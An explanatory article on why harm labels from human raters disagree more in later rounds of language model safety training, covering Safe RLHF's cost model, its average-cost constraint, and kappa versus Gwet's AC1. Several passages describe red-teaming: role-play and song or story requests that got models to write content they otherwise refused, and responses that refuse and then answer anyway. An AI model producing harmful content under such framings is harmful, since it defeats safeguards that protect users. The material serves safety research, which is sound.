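# Annotator disagreement on harm labels in later rounds of language model safety training

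## How are harm labels collected and used in repeated safety training?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to avoid harmful output, and much of that training relies on human judgement. A rater reads a response and marks it harmful or safe, and this mark is called a harm label. Two raters sometimes give the same response different labels. Researchers study how often this annotator disagreement happens, why it happens, and how it affects the models trained on those labels.

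Safety training usually runs in rounds. In each round, a developer samples outputs from the current model, pays raters to label them, and fits a second model, called the cost model, to the labels so that it can score new outputs for harm automatically. The developer then trains the language model against those scores and repeats the process with the improved model. Researchers call the language model under training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) for a rule that maps situations to actions, in this case prompts to responses. Blatant failures become rare in later rounds, and the outputs that raters still call harmful may be mostly cases on which careful people disagree. Whether that happens, and whether it matters, depends on what raters see and how the developer uses their labels.

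### Prompts, responses and labels

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) documents three full rounds of safety training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high scores from another model that imitates human preferences. The Peking University group started from Alpaca-7B, a chat model with about seven billion parameters, and named the models from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. The work is dated, since Alpaca is based on Meta's first Llama model and Llama 2 was already out when they wrote. But they published their labelling rules, their loss functions and the settings of every round, so the method is easy to follow.

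Each round starts with a set of prompts, which in the first round came mainly from public datasets of safety-related questions. The researchers mixed in ordinary requests unrelated to safety and adjusted the mixture at the start of each round. From the second round on, they also wrote new prompts by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output.

The researchers then collected three to six different responses to each prompt from the current policy. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 0.001 to 1.2. With $k$ responses there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to compare, so three responses give three pairs and six give fifteen.

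Raters worked in two stages, following a procedure that Ji, Liu and colleagues set out in *BeaverTails* (2023), a sister project. In the first stage, a rater read the prompt and response together and checked them for 14 categories of harm, which ranged from narrow ones, such as animal abuse, to very broad ones, such as "Controversial Topics, Politics". The rater labeled the exchange harmful if it posed a risk in any category and safe otherwise. Because the rater judged the exchange as a whole, an alarming question counted as safe if the response defused it.

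In the second stage, a rater sees several responses to one prompt, with their first-stage labels attached, and ranks them separately by helpfulness and by harm. For example, Ji and colleagues consider accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine both helpful and extremely harmful. Every response labeled safe must rank as less harmful than every response labeled harmful. Raters who think an attached label is wrong can object, and the research team then re-examines the comparison. When both responses in a pair have the same label, only the ranking distinguishes them.

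### The cost model and its zero point

The cost model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $C(y,x)$. Above zero means harmful, below zero means safe. To fit it, Dai and colleagues take each ranked pair, write $y_w$ for the more harmful response and $y_l$ for the less harmful one, and turn each harm label into a sign $s$, which is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for safe. Training then minimises this loss:

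$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(C(y_w,x) - C(y_l,x))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w C(y_w,x)) + \log \sigma(s_l C(y_l,x))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The first half of the loss is the ranking term. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning contest results into scores, in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The term shrinks as the score of the more harmful response rises relative to that of the less harmful one. Adding 100 to every score does not change the term, so a developer could not determine from rankings alone which responses are acceptable.

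The second half of the loss, the classification term, sets the zero point of the cost scale. If a rater labelled a response harmful, the term adds about 0.13 to the loss when the cost model scores the response $+2$, and about 2.13 when the score is $-2$. Training therefore pushes harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Dai and colleagues interpret each harm label as a comparison with an imaginary response $y_0$ whose cost is exactly zero. Zero has no meaning apart from the labels, so it sits wherever the raters, taken together, drew the line between harmful and safe.

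Both the ranking and classification terms in the cost model's training loss seem useful. Ji and colleagues tried replacing the cost model with 14 yes-or-no classifiers, one per harm category, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies with the original Alpaca-7B on harmlessness. The policy trained with the cost model won 82.57% of comparisons, against 64.50% when the cost was the highest of the 14 classifier scores and 59.07% when it was their mean. The exact margins deserve some caution because GPT-4 was the judge, but Dai and colleagues also found a plain safety classifier much less effective. Without the classification term, the cost would have no zero point separating safe responses from harmful ones, so developers would have no threshold to train against.

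### The constraint on average cost

Alongside the cost model Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings. What they wanted was a policy with the highest possible reward whose every response costs zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot readily guarantee something about every possible response, so they settled for a constraint on the average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathcal{J}_R \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{J}_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0$$

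$\mathcal{J}_R$ is the average reward, and $d$ is a margin that the developer chooses. In the first round $d$ was 0, so the average cost had to stay at or below zero. In the second and third rounds $d$ was 3, so the average cost had to be $-3$ or lower.

The average cost can satisfy the constraint even when one response in ten is clearly harmful. For example, nine responses with a cost of $-4$ and one with a cost of $+6$ average exactly $-3$, which meets the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the finished model meets even the average constraint, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee.

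To enforce the constraint the researchers used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ that sets how much cost counts against reward. Training adjusts the policy to make $-\mathcal{J}_R + \lambda \mathcal{J}_C$ small while it adjusts $\lambda$ in the opposite direction, by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \, \lambda_k \, \mathcal{J}_C$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a running average of recent cost scores stands in for the true mean. Suppose, with the first round's settings of $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that the average cost is $+2$. The constraint is broken, and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.02. At an average of $-2$ it falls to about 0.98. The steps are small but there are many of them, and harm weighs more and more heavily until the policy complies. Under the second round's margin the same average of $-2$ breaks the constraint and pushes $\lambda$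 up, although the cost model scores the typical response as safe.

Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the moving multiplier. However, the moving multiplier depends on the cost model's scale, so an error in the harm labels can shift the scores and change the pressure on the policy.

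### Why each round needs new labels

A cost model learns from the responses available when raters did the labelling. Training then changes the policy's responses, and the old labels cover the new ones poorly. On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for Beaver-v3. Most of the safety-related prompts from the public datasets no longer produced harmful responses, so they were of little further use for training.

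The red-teamers also needed a trained policy before they could attack it. Dai and colleagues report that the model says no when asked directly whether restricting access to education is a good thing, but that Beaver-v2 may comply when asked to explain the advantages of doing so. The researchers give this need for a trained policy as their reason for not pooling all the data into one large training run. The later data was also harder to fit, and the cost model was less accurate at telling safe responses from harmful ones after the first round.

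### The raters and the 90% rule

A local data-annotation firm recruited the raters for Safe RLHF. The firm tested about 200 applicants against the researchers' answer keys, and the 70 who matched at least 90% of the answers stayed. They worked from two guides, one on the harm categories and one on the rankings, because early consultations had shown that raters found it hard to judge helpfulness and harm separately.

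Finished work went in batches to the firm's quality team and then to the researchers. The researchers re-checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. Two researchers had to agree to reject a batch. The firm and the researchers discussed questions in joint meetings, sometimes daily. Dai and colleagues say they did not require 100% agreement because it was unrealistic and unaffordable, and because insisting on it might have imposed the researchers' own biases on the raters.

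The 90% figure measures how closely raters match the researchers, not how closely they match one another. Both the entry test and the batch check favour people who read the rules as the researchers do, so the 70 raters who remained probably agree with one another more than the original 200 would have. The batch check is also imprecise. If the true match rate in a batch were 85%, a sample of 50 labels would still pass about one time in five.

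### Two ways of measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the simplest measure of agreement between raters, is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can't be calculated for the first release of BeaverTails, which assigned each response to a single rater. In the larger release, each response received 3.34 annotations on average, and Ji and colleagues report raw agreement of 81.68% on the safe-or-harmful label and 60.91% on the harm ranking. Dai and colleagues report 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when raters had to give one overall preference. They do not split these figures by round.

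Some of that agreement would occur if the raters were guessing. In the larger release of BeaverTails 55.36% of the labels are "harmful" and 44.64% are "safe". Two people who ignored the text and handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree about 50.6% of the time, since $0.5536^2 + 0.4464^2 \approx 0.506$. Chance-corrected agreement takes this out:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that guessing would give. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing. For the BeaverTails harm labels it comes to about 0.63. For the harm rankings, if a guesser would match another guesser half the time, it is only about 0.22. On this arithmetic, raters find it much easier to agree on whether a response is harmful than on which of two responses is worse.

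Several measures share this formula but calculate $p_e$ differently. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and uses each rater's own labelling rates. Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups and uses a single pooled rate. Krippendorff's alpha also uses pooled rates, and allows missing labels and graded scales. For two labels, Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of "harmful" labels. On the BeaverTails figures, AC1 is about 0.64, almost the same as the pooled result above, because the two labels are nearly balanced.

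### Human labels beside AI raters and written policies

Researchers kept the cost model but changed other parts of the method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training three models takes too much memory and computation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same loop to prompts with images, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and balances reward against cost during text generation.

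Large developers describe a more mixed practice. In the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic says that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that the training after the initial learning from raw text aims at the values in a written constitution. The card's section on crowd workers does not give their number or rate of agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic trained an earlier model with both RLHF and RLAIF, a variant in which an AI model supplies the feedback.

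OpenAI relies heavily on written policies. For GPT-5, it introduced "safe-completions", a training method that rewards the most helpful answer its safety policy allows. The method judges the output instead of sorting users by intent. The main safety score for GPT-5.6 likewise records whether OpenAI's relevant policy disallows the output. Humans still help find hard cases. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on requests from real use and from human red-teamers.

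A model can also apply a policy directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two free-to-download models that read a developer's policy and label content under it. A developer can then change a rule by editing the policy, whereas a classifier trained on human labels might need new labels. However, TechInformed, a trade publication, relays OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

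In recent safety benchmarks, people often check labels that language models produced first. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, five language models judged each item against explicit rules, and ten human annotators per item then agreed with the result 81.6% of the time on average. This figure does not measure how often the annotators agreed with each other. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, used GPT-4o as the judge and had 18 bilingual annotators re-label 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, or 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe", counted as partial agreement.

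*Paved with True Intents* (2026) returned to having people label first, using prompts chosen for their difficulty. Annotators wrote what they thought the user intended, then judged whether the prompt was harmful. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Their labels matched those in the existing dataset WildGuardMix on 72% of prompts, and the mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts.

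## Why would removing obvious failures leave disputed ones?

Raters agree most readily about extreme cases. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* rated 225 prompts more than once on a four-point scale, which gave 945 pairs of ratings. Both raters chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of the pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%, and most disagreements fell between neighbouring points on the scale. If safety training removes the plainly harmful outputs first, the outputs that raters still flag should come increasingly from the middle of such a scale. A simple probability calculation makes this argument precise and also shows that disputed flags can become common even with no borderline outputs.

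### The chance that a rater flags an output

Give each output a number $p$, the probability that a rater drawn at random from the pool labels it harmful. Two raters disagree if one flags the output and the other does not, which can happen in either order. If they label independently, the probability of disagreement is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is 3.92% when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98 and peaks at 50% when $p$ is 0.5. Borderline outputs are those with $p$ near 0.5.

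The formula does not depend on why raters split. Every rater might be unsure, or half might be sure of one answer and half of the other. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Meta's Llama 2-Chat models, gives an example that looks more like the second case. In one output, Tanaka had never been to Lebanon because he was too busy with his job as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked it as harmful, and a North African annotator did not.

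### An early round and a late round

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs in an early round and 10,000 in a late one. In the early round, 50% are plainly harmful ($p = 0.98$), 10% are borderline ($p = 0.5$) and 40% are plainly safe ($p = 0.02$). In the late round, the shares are 1%, 4% and 95%. These numbers are invented, but the fall in harmful outputs is about as steep as the one Dai and colleagues measured between Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3.

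The plainly harmful and plainly safe outputs have the same disagreement rate, 0.0392, so the total disagreement is

$$\text{early: } 0.90 \times 0.0392 + 0.10 \times 0.5 \approx 0.085$$

$$\text{late: } 0.96 \times 0.0392 + 0.04 \times 0.5 \approx 0.058$$

Over all outputs, then, raters disagree less in the late round, 5.8% of the time against 8.5%. *Llama 2* (2023) provides some support for this, reporting higher agreement on safety ratings for models that rarely broke the safety rules than for models that often did. However, it compared different models, not successive rounds of one model.

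The flagged outputs look very different, and developers care about them most because they are the failures still to fix. If one rater labels every output and a second rater checks each flag, the chance that the second rater rejects a flag is the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the average of $p$, where $p$ is the probability that a rater flags a given output.

| Type of output | Early: flags | Early: rejected | Late: flags | Late: rejected |
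|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 4,900 | 98 | 98 | 2 |
| Borderline | 500 | 250 | 200 | 100 |
| Plainly safe | 80 | 78 | 190 | 186 |
| All | 5,480 | 426 | 488 | 288 |

In the early round, the second rater rejects 426 of 5,480 flags, or about 8%. In the late round, the second rater rejects 288 of 488, or 59%, though the raters are no worse and the rules are the same. Disagreement can therefore rise among flagged outputs without rising among all outputs in the same data, and a chance-corrected score such as kappa can move differently from raw agreement.

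### Borderline outputs and mistaken flags

Borderline outputs make up 9% of the flags in the early round and 41% in the late one, even though the late round has fewer borderline outputs. This is usually what people mean when they say that only the hard cases remain. But mistaken flags on plainly safe outputs also grow, from 1.5% of the flags to 39%, because the late round has 9,500 safe outputs that annotators can flag by mistake. These mistaken flags account for 186 of the 288 rejections.

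If raters never mislabeled clear cases, the early round would have 5,500 flags with 250 rejected, and the late round would have 300 with 100 rejected. The rejection rate would still rise from 4.5% to 33%, with all the rejections coming from borderline outputs.

Suppose the slips remain but the 400 borderline outputs of the late round are plainly safe instead. The first rater flags 296 outputs and the second rejects 196 of them (66%). The rejection rate is higher without any borderline outputs because a second rater rejects a mistaken flag nearly every time, but a flag on a borderline output only half the time. A high rejection rate in a late round is therefore poor evidence that the remaining failures are borderline.

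The late rejection rate depends heavily on the slip rate. A 2% slip rate is a stricter standard than the 90% match with the researchers' labels that Dai and colleagues required, although some of that 10% allowance would cover hard cases. If raters mistakenly flagged 0.5% of the plainly safe outputs, the late rejection rate would be 43%.

More raters can separate the two causes. If five more raters review a flagged output, the chance that none of them flags it is about 90% for a plainly safe output and 3% for a borderline one. However, if a dataset counts any single flag, adding raters also increases the number of mistaken flags. With three raters per output, at least one would flag about 560 of the 9,500 plainly safe outputs, compared with 350 of the 400 borderline ones. The developer therefore has to look at how many raters flagged each output.

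### Harm rankings approach a coin toss

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks one response of a pair as more harmful with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is that response's harm score minus the other's. Two independent raters then disagree with probability $2\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which is 3.5% when $\Delta$ is 4, 21% when it is 2, 39% when it is 1, and 50% when the two responses are equally harmful.

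Across all pairs of outputs in the same two rounds, disagreement over rankings rises from about 22% to about 46%, while disagreement over labels falls. A harm label counts as a comparison with a response of cost zero, so $p = \sigma(C)$. A plainly harmful output with $p = 0.98$ therefore has a cost of about $+3.9$, a borderline output has a cost of 0, and a plainly safe one has a cost of about $-3.9$. Two outputs drawn at random are of the same type 42% of the time in the early mix and 90% of the time in the late mix, where the matching pairs are nearly always two safe outputs.

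The rise is probably too large. Real pairs answer the same prompt and resemble each other even in early rounds, so the early figure should be higher than 22%. Safe responses also differ, and raters should easily rank a polite refusal at $-7$ against a cautious overview at $-3$. But the direction seems right, since raters have less harm to compare as both responses become harmless.

Meta found a similar pattern with its safety reward model, which scores responses for safety and so does a similar job to the cost model. It predicted the raters' choice 94.3% of the time on pairs where they called one response "significantly better", and 55.3% of the time where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. Accuracy was 56.9% when both responses were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. A weak model would also do badly on close pairs, so these figures do not directly measure how much the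 raters agreed. However, Meta's researchers do say that raters agreed with each other more when the two responses were more distinct, and that near-ties became more common over successive batches.

*Compare without Despair* (2024) found a similar pattern in preferences unrelated to harm. It measured separability, or how easily one can tell two models' outputs apart on a given input. Most sets of ratings were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or less, and fewer than half were when it was about 0.4.

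Developers can counter the shrinking gaps by choosing which pairs of responses to train on. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses per prompt and trained models on pairs at different distances apart in a reward model's scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a win rate of 48.18% on a general instruction-following benchmark. Pairing responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.63%. Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, kept only pairs that a reference model scored far apart, and got better results from 30–50% of the data. Both studies concern helpfulness. Filtering harm rankings the same way would leave fewer disputes in the training data, but a very safe policy may offer few wide gaps to choose from.

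The two-stage procedure requires rankings to respect the harm labels, so mistakenly flagging one of two equally safe responses as harmful can also turn what should be a tie into an apparently firm ranking.

### Does red-teaming select borderline outputs?

The two-round example assumes a particular mix of outputs. Borderline cases should arguably make up a growing share of the failures because developers keep the red-team prompts that get past the current policy. A policy that refuses most harmful requests will fail mainly on requests that resemble legitimate ones. On the kept prompts, the policy therefore sometimes refuses and sometimes complies, and raters may disagree about its outputs.

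The last step of this argument is weak. On such a prompt, the policy might refuse five times and write a complete bomb recipe the sixth time, and raters would have no trouble labeling any of the six. The responses vary from sample to sample, but a borderline output would have to mix refusal and compliance within one response.

This does sometimes happen. Dai and colleagues sorted the successful attacks on their models into four types. In one, "partial harmfulness", the model refuses and gives harmful information anyway, or gives the information and then criticises it. They regard this as an intermediate state on the way to a model that is both helpful and harmless. Meta's red-teamers noticed the same behaviour in slightly later versions of Llama 2-Chat, which called a request inappropriate and then answered it. They say the latest versions no longer did so. However, a response that gives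 a warning followed by working instructions may still be plainly harmful under the written rules.

*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* provides better evidence of actual disputes. Its annotators disagreed in 45 cases over whether Llama 2-Chat 7B had simply refused or had refused in a harmful way. One would expect such outputs from a policy that has learnt caution, though annotators disagreed on only about 6% of annotations overall.

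*Paved with True Intents* is the clearest case of deliberate selection. It sampled prompts that a strong guard model (a classifier that screens text for harm) had misclassified, and it attributes its moderate kappa of 0.55 to that choice. If harmful and safe labels were about equally common, that kappa would mean roughly 22% of pairs disagreed on whether a prompt was harmful. So the disagreements between neighbouring points on the scale include many that cross the line between safe and harmful. But the annotators judged prompts, and red-teamers choose prompts that make the model being trained fail, which may not be the prompts that confuse a classifier. The result makes selection a plausible cause of disagreement but doesn't show that it operates in safety training.

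### Does an average constraint pull responses to the border?

A second argument is that the training itself can bring risky details back. Safe RLHF effectively trains the policy to maximize $R - \lambda C$, where $R$ is a response's reward and $C$ is its cost. Suppose adding a useful but risky detail raises the reward by 1 and the cost by 1.5. This lowers the score by 0.5 when $\lambda = 1$ but raises it by 0.25 when $\lambda = 0.5$. Once the average cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ shrinks and adding such details begins to raise the score. Optimizing for helpfulness then raises the average cost back to the limit.

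Individual responses need not gather at the border, however. The training score applies the same penalty for moving a response from $-8$ to $-6.5$ as for moving one from $-1$ to $+0.5$, so nothing in the score makes responses stop just short of zero. The limit in the second and third rounds was also an average of $-3$, and if the cost model is well calibrated, a response at $-3$ has only a 4.7% chance of being flagged. The argument fits the first round best, where the limit was zero, but disputed outputs are supposed to accumulate in the later rounds. An average of $-3$ allows a group of borderline responses offset by very safe ones, but doesn't require it.

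OpenAI's method, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), rewards each response separately by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets a score between 0 and 1. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 therefore earns 0.6, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns 0.5, so this reward, too, can favour the borderline answer.

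Their results fit the idea that the remaining failures are milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 42.7% of the unsafe responses from o3, an older model trained to refuse, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated responses on a four-point scale from "unsafe" to "safe". In the controlled comparison, where only the safety training differed, clearly unsafe responses fell by 33%, while all unsafe responses, including "borderline unsafe" ones, fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%. A larger share of the remaining unsafe responses was therefore borderline.

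I put more weight on that comparison than on any other evidence for the mechanism, but it compares two training methods, while the mechanism concerns successive rounds. Mild violations are also not necessarily disputed, since reviewers could all agree that a response is slightly unsafe.

Meta found some evidence that removing obvious failures doesn't leave mostly disputed ones. Its researchers scored responses from two versions of Llama 2-Chat on the same safety test set, one trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and one without. The adversarial training reduced the number of low safety scores and produced a cluster of high ones. If it had strongly pushed responses towards the borderline, more scores should have fallen in the middle. But because the test set stayed the same, this is weak evidence about new prompts that red-teamers write against the improved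 policy.

### When the mechanism fails

The two-round example holds $p$ fixed for each type of output, but raters' judgments may change as the mix of outputs changes. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, explains that observers usually report fewer targets when targets are rare. Levari and colleagues found the opposite, and feedback on each answer can affect which way judgments shift. In *Hip fracture or not?*, novices gave more "present" answers when fractures were rare, while experts gave more when fractures were common. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's idea of mental illness widened slightly as clear symptoms became rarer.

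None of these studies involved harm labels, but a small shift of this kind would matter. If raters in the late round flagged 4% of the plainly safe outputs instead of 2%, disagreement over all outputs would be 9.3%, above the early round's 8.5%. If they instead became stricter about what counts as harm and flagged 0.5%, disagreement would be 3.0%.

New attacks can also bring obvious failures back. Over several rounds of red-teaming, the success rate of Meta's testers against the 7B model fell from 1.8 prompts per person per hour to 0.45, which is still about one every two hours. New versions rejected 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises, so the remaining successes depended heavily on finding new approaches. Testers found that asking for a song or a story could reliably get the model to write content it otherwise refused to write. Role-play worked against the Beaver models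 too. Such attacks can produce a full set of dangerous instructions, which raters are unlikely to disagree about.

Suppose that after such an attack, 20% of the late round's outputs are plainly harmful, 4% are borderline and 76% are plainly safe. The first rater now flags 2,312 of the 10,000 outputs, and the second rejects 288 of those flags, as many as before. Disagreement over all outputs stays at 5.8%, but the share of flags that the second rater rejects falls from 59% to about 12%.

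## Can an agreement score fall when raters are no worse?

A chance-corrected score can fall sharply while raters work exactly as before. In the two-round example, only the mix of outputs changes between rounds. Raw agreement rises from 91% to 94% and Gwet's AC1 rises from 0.83 to 0.94, but Cohen's kappa, calculated from the same labels, falls from 0.83 to 0.38.

### Kappa and AC1 in the two rounds

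The two scores differ only in the chance term $p_e$ of the formula $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. If rater A flags a share $q_A$ of the outputs and rater B a share $q_B$, with average $q$, then

$$p_e^{\kappa} = q_A q_B + (1-q_A)(1-q_B) \qquad\qquad p_e^{AC1} = 2q(1-q)$$

In the early round, each rater flags 5,480 of the 10,000 outputs, so $q_A = q_B = 0.548$, and raw agreement is 0.915:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.915 - 0.505}{1 - 0.505} \approx 0.83 \qquad\qquad AC1 = \frac{0.915 - 0.495}{1 - 0.495} \approx 0.83$$

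In the late round, a rater flags only 0.0488 of the outputs and raw agreement is 0.942:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.942 - 0.907}{1 - 0.907} \approx 0.38 \qquad\qquad AC1 = \frac{0.942 - 0.093}{1 - 0.093} \approx 0.94$$

Kappa can be written as $1 - (1-p_o)/(1-p_e)$, which is one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Between the early and late rounds, actual disagreement falls from 8.5% to 5.8%. Chance disagreement falls much further, from 49.5% to 9.3%, because two raters who rarely flag anything would seldom disagree even if they flagged at random. Actual disagreement therefore rises from 17% of the chance level to 62%, which lowers kappa.

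When both raters flag equally often, the denominator for AC1 is the *agreement* expected from guessing. This rises from 50% to 91%, so the ratio shrinks and the score goes up.

Kappa would fall even if every output were plainly harmful or plainly safe. Suppose raters label 98% of each kind correctly. Raw agreement is then 96% whatever the mix, but kappa is 0.92 when half the outputs are harmful and 0.32 when 1% are. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, give a medical example in which a test that is right 95% of the time on both sick and healthy people has a kappa of 0.14 if 1% of people are sick.

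### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa assumes that the same two people label every item, which is rarely true of crowd labelling. Fleiss' kappa uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each output, averaged over all outputs. If two of five raters flag an output, four of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that output is 40%.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) defines Krippendorff's alpha by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows missing labels, but *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, stresses that it excludes outputs with only one rating. If a developer sends a tenth of a batch to a second rater, alpha measures agreement only on that tenth. With many outputs and no missing labels, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly equal, so both fall in the late round, as Cohen's kappa does.

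### The kappa paradox and the case for AC1

Feinstein and Cicchetti identified two paradoxes in a pair of 1990 papers titled "High agreement but low kappa". One is the collapse shown above. The other is that kappa can be higher when raters differ in how often they use a label, as a strict rater and a lenient one would. In the handbook chapter's example, one rater puts 55 of 100 items in a category, the other puts 40 there, and they agree on 75 items. Cohen's kappa is 0.51, slightly higher than the 0.50 that results from pooling the two rates, as Fleiss' kappa does.

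Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, traces the fall in kappa to its chance term. Kappa's formula treats every label as a possible guess, although raters know the answer to most items. Gwet assumes instead that raters are certain about some items and flip a fair coin for the rest. When at least one rater flips a coin, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so he approximates it by $4q(1-q)$, which is near 0 when one label is rare and 1 when the two are balanced. His coefficient, AC1, uses half of that value as its chance term.

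Gwet simulated ratings in which 95% of items belonged to one category and each rater guessed on 5% of items. Kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true reliability, depending on the number of items, while AC1 stayed within 1%. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, compared the two on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients. They concluded that AC1 was more stable and less affected by how common a diagnosis was. Xie (2013) also argues for AC1 over kappa.

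### The case against AC1

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that $2q(1-q)$ is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*, so subtracting it from observed agreement gives raters a higher score for using one label most of the time. They also object to the simulation because its "true" reliability came from the same coin-flip model that produced AC1.

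In the late round, two people who ignored the text and flagged 4.88% of outputs at random would agree 90.7% of the time. Their kappa would be 0, but their AC1 would be 0.90, close to the real raters' 0.94. In the early round, random guessers who matched the raters' flag rate would have an AC1 of only 0.02. An AC1 of 0.90 can therefore reflect good rating in the early round but random guessing in the late one.

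The coin-flip approximation also fits the early round badly. With a flag rate of 0.548, $4q(1-q)$ is 0.99, which implies that guessing affected nearly every output. But the labels were balanced because half the outputs were plainly harmful. Gwet shows that AC1's bias is largest when the two categories are equally common.

His own example of the paradox can also be used to argue against AC1. Two raters sorted 125 people into two categories. They agreed on the common category 118 times, disagreed seven times, and never agreed on the rare one. Raw agreement is 94.4%, the pooled version of kappa is −0.03, and AC1 is 0.94. If the rare category were "harmful", one rater would have flagged two outputs and the other five, with no output in common. The negative score is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether raters recognise harm.

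In fact, when both raters flag equally often, kappa can be calculated from flagged outputs alone. Let $s$ be the probability that a second rater confirms a flag. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{s - q}{1 - q}$$

In the early round $s$ is 92%, and in the late round it is 41%, since the second rater rejects 59% of flags. Putting 0.41 and 0.0488 into the formula gives a kappa of 0.38. The fall in kappa therefore reflects a real drop in the share of flags the second rater confirms, but it isn't evidence that the raters got worse. Replacing kappa with AC1 would hide that drop.

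The better remedy is to report agreement on each label separately. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends this measure, called specific agreement, to doctors because they need an absolute measure and kappa is a relative one. Between the two rounds, agreement on "safe" rises from 91% to 97%, while agreement on "harmful" falls from 92% to 41%.

Researchers still disagree about which agreement statistic to use. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) used AC1 where some answers were very common. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints about kappa and alpha since 2013, and cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data.

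### Which outputs get a second rating

Kappa also depends on which outputs the developer sends to a second rater. For the late round, a random sample gives 0.38. If the developer keeps borderline outputs at 4% of the sample but splits the rest equally between plainly harmful and plainly safe ones, kappa rises to 0.88, although the raters disagree just as often. A sample with equal shares of harmful, borderline and safe outputs gives 0.61, and a sample of only borderline outputs gives 0. If the second rater sees only outputs that the first one flagged, Cohen's kappa is also exactly 0, because the first rater's label never varies.

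Erdmann and colleagues call both balanced and grey-area samples mistakes, though they found several papers that recommended balanced ones. They give the example of a study in which four doctors examined 24 patients for a sign of lung disease, with a kappa of 0.50. If 10% of those patients had the sign, the same error rates would give a kappa of only 0.10 in a group where 1% had it.

They advise sampling at random from the population the score is meant to describe. For safety training, a developer has to choose that population, and kappa will be different for ordinary user requests than for red-team prompts.

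### What counts as a label

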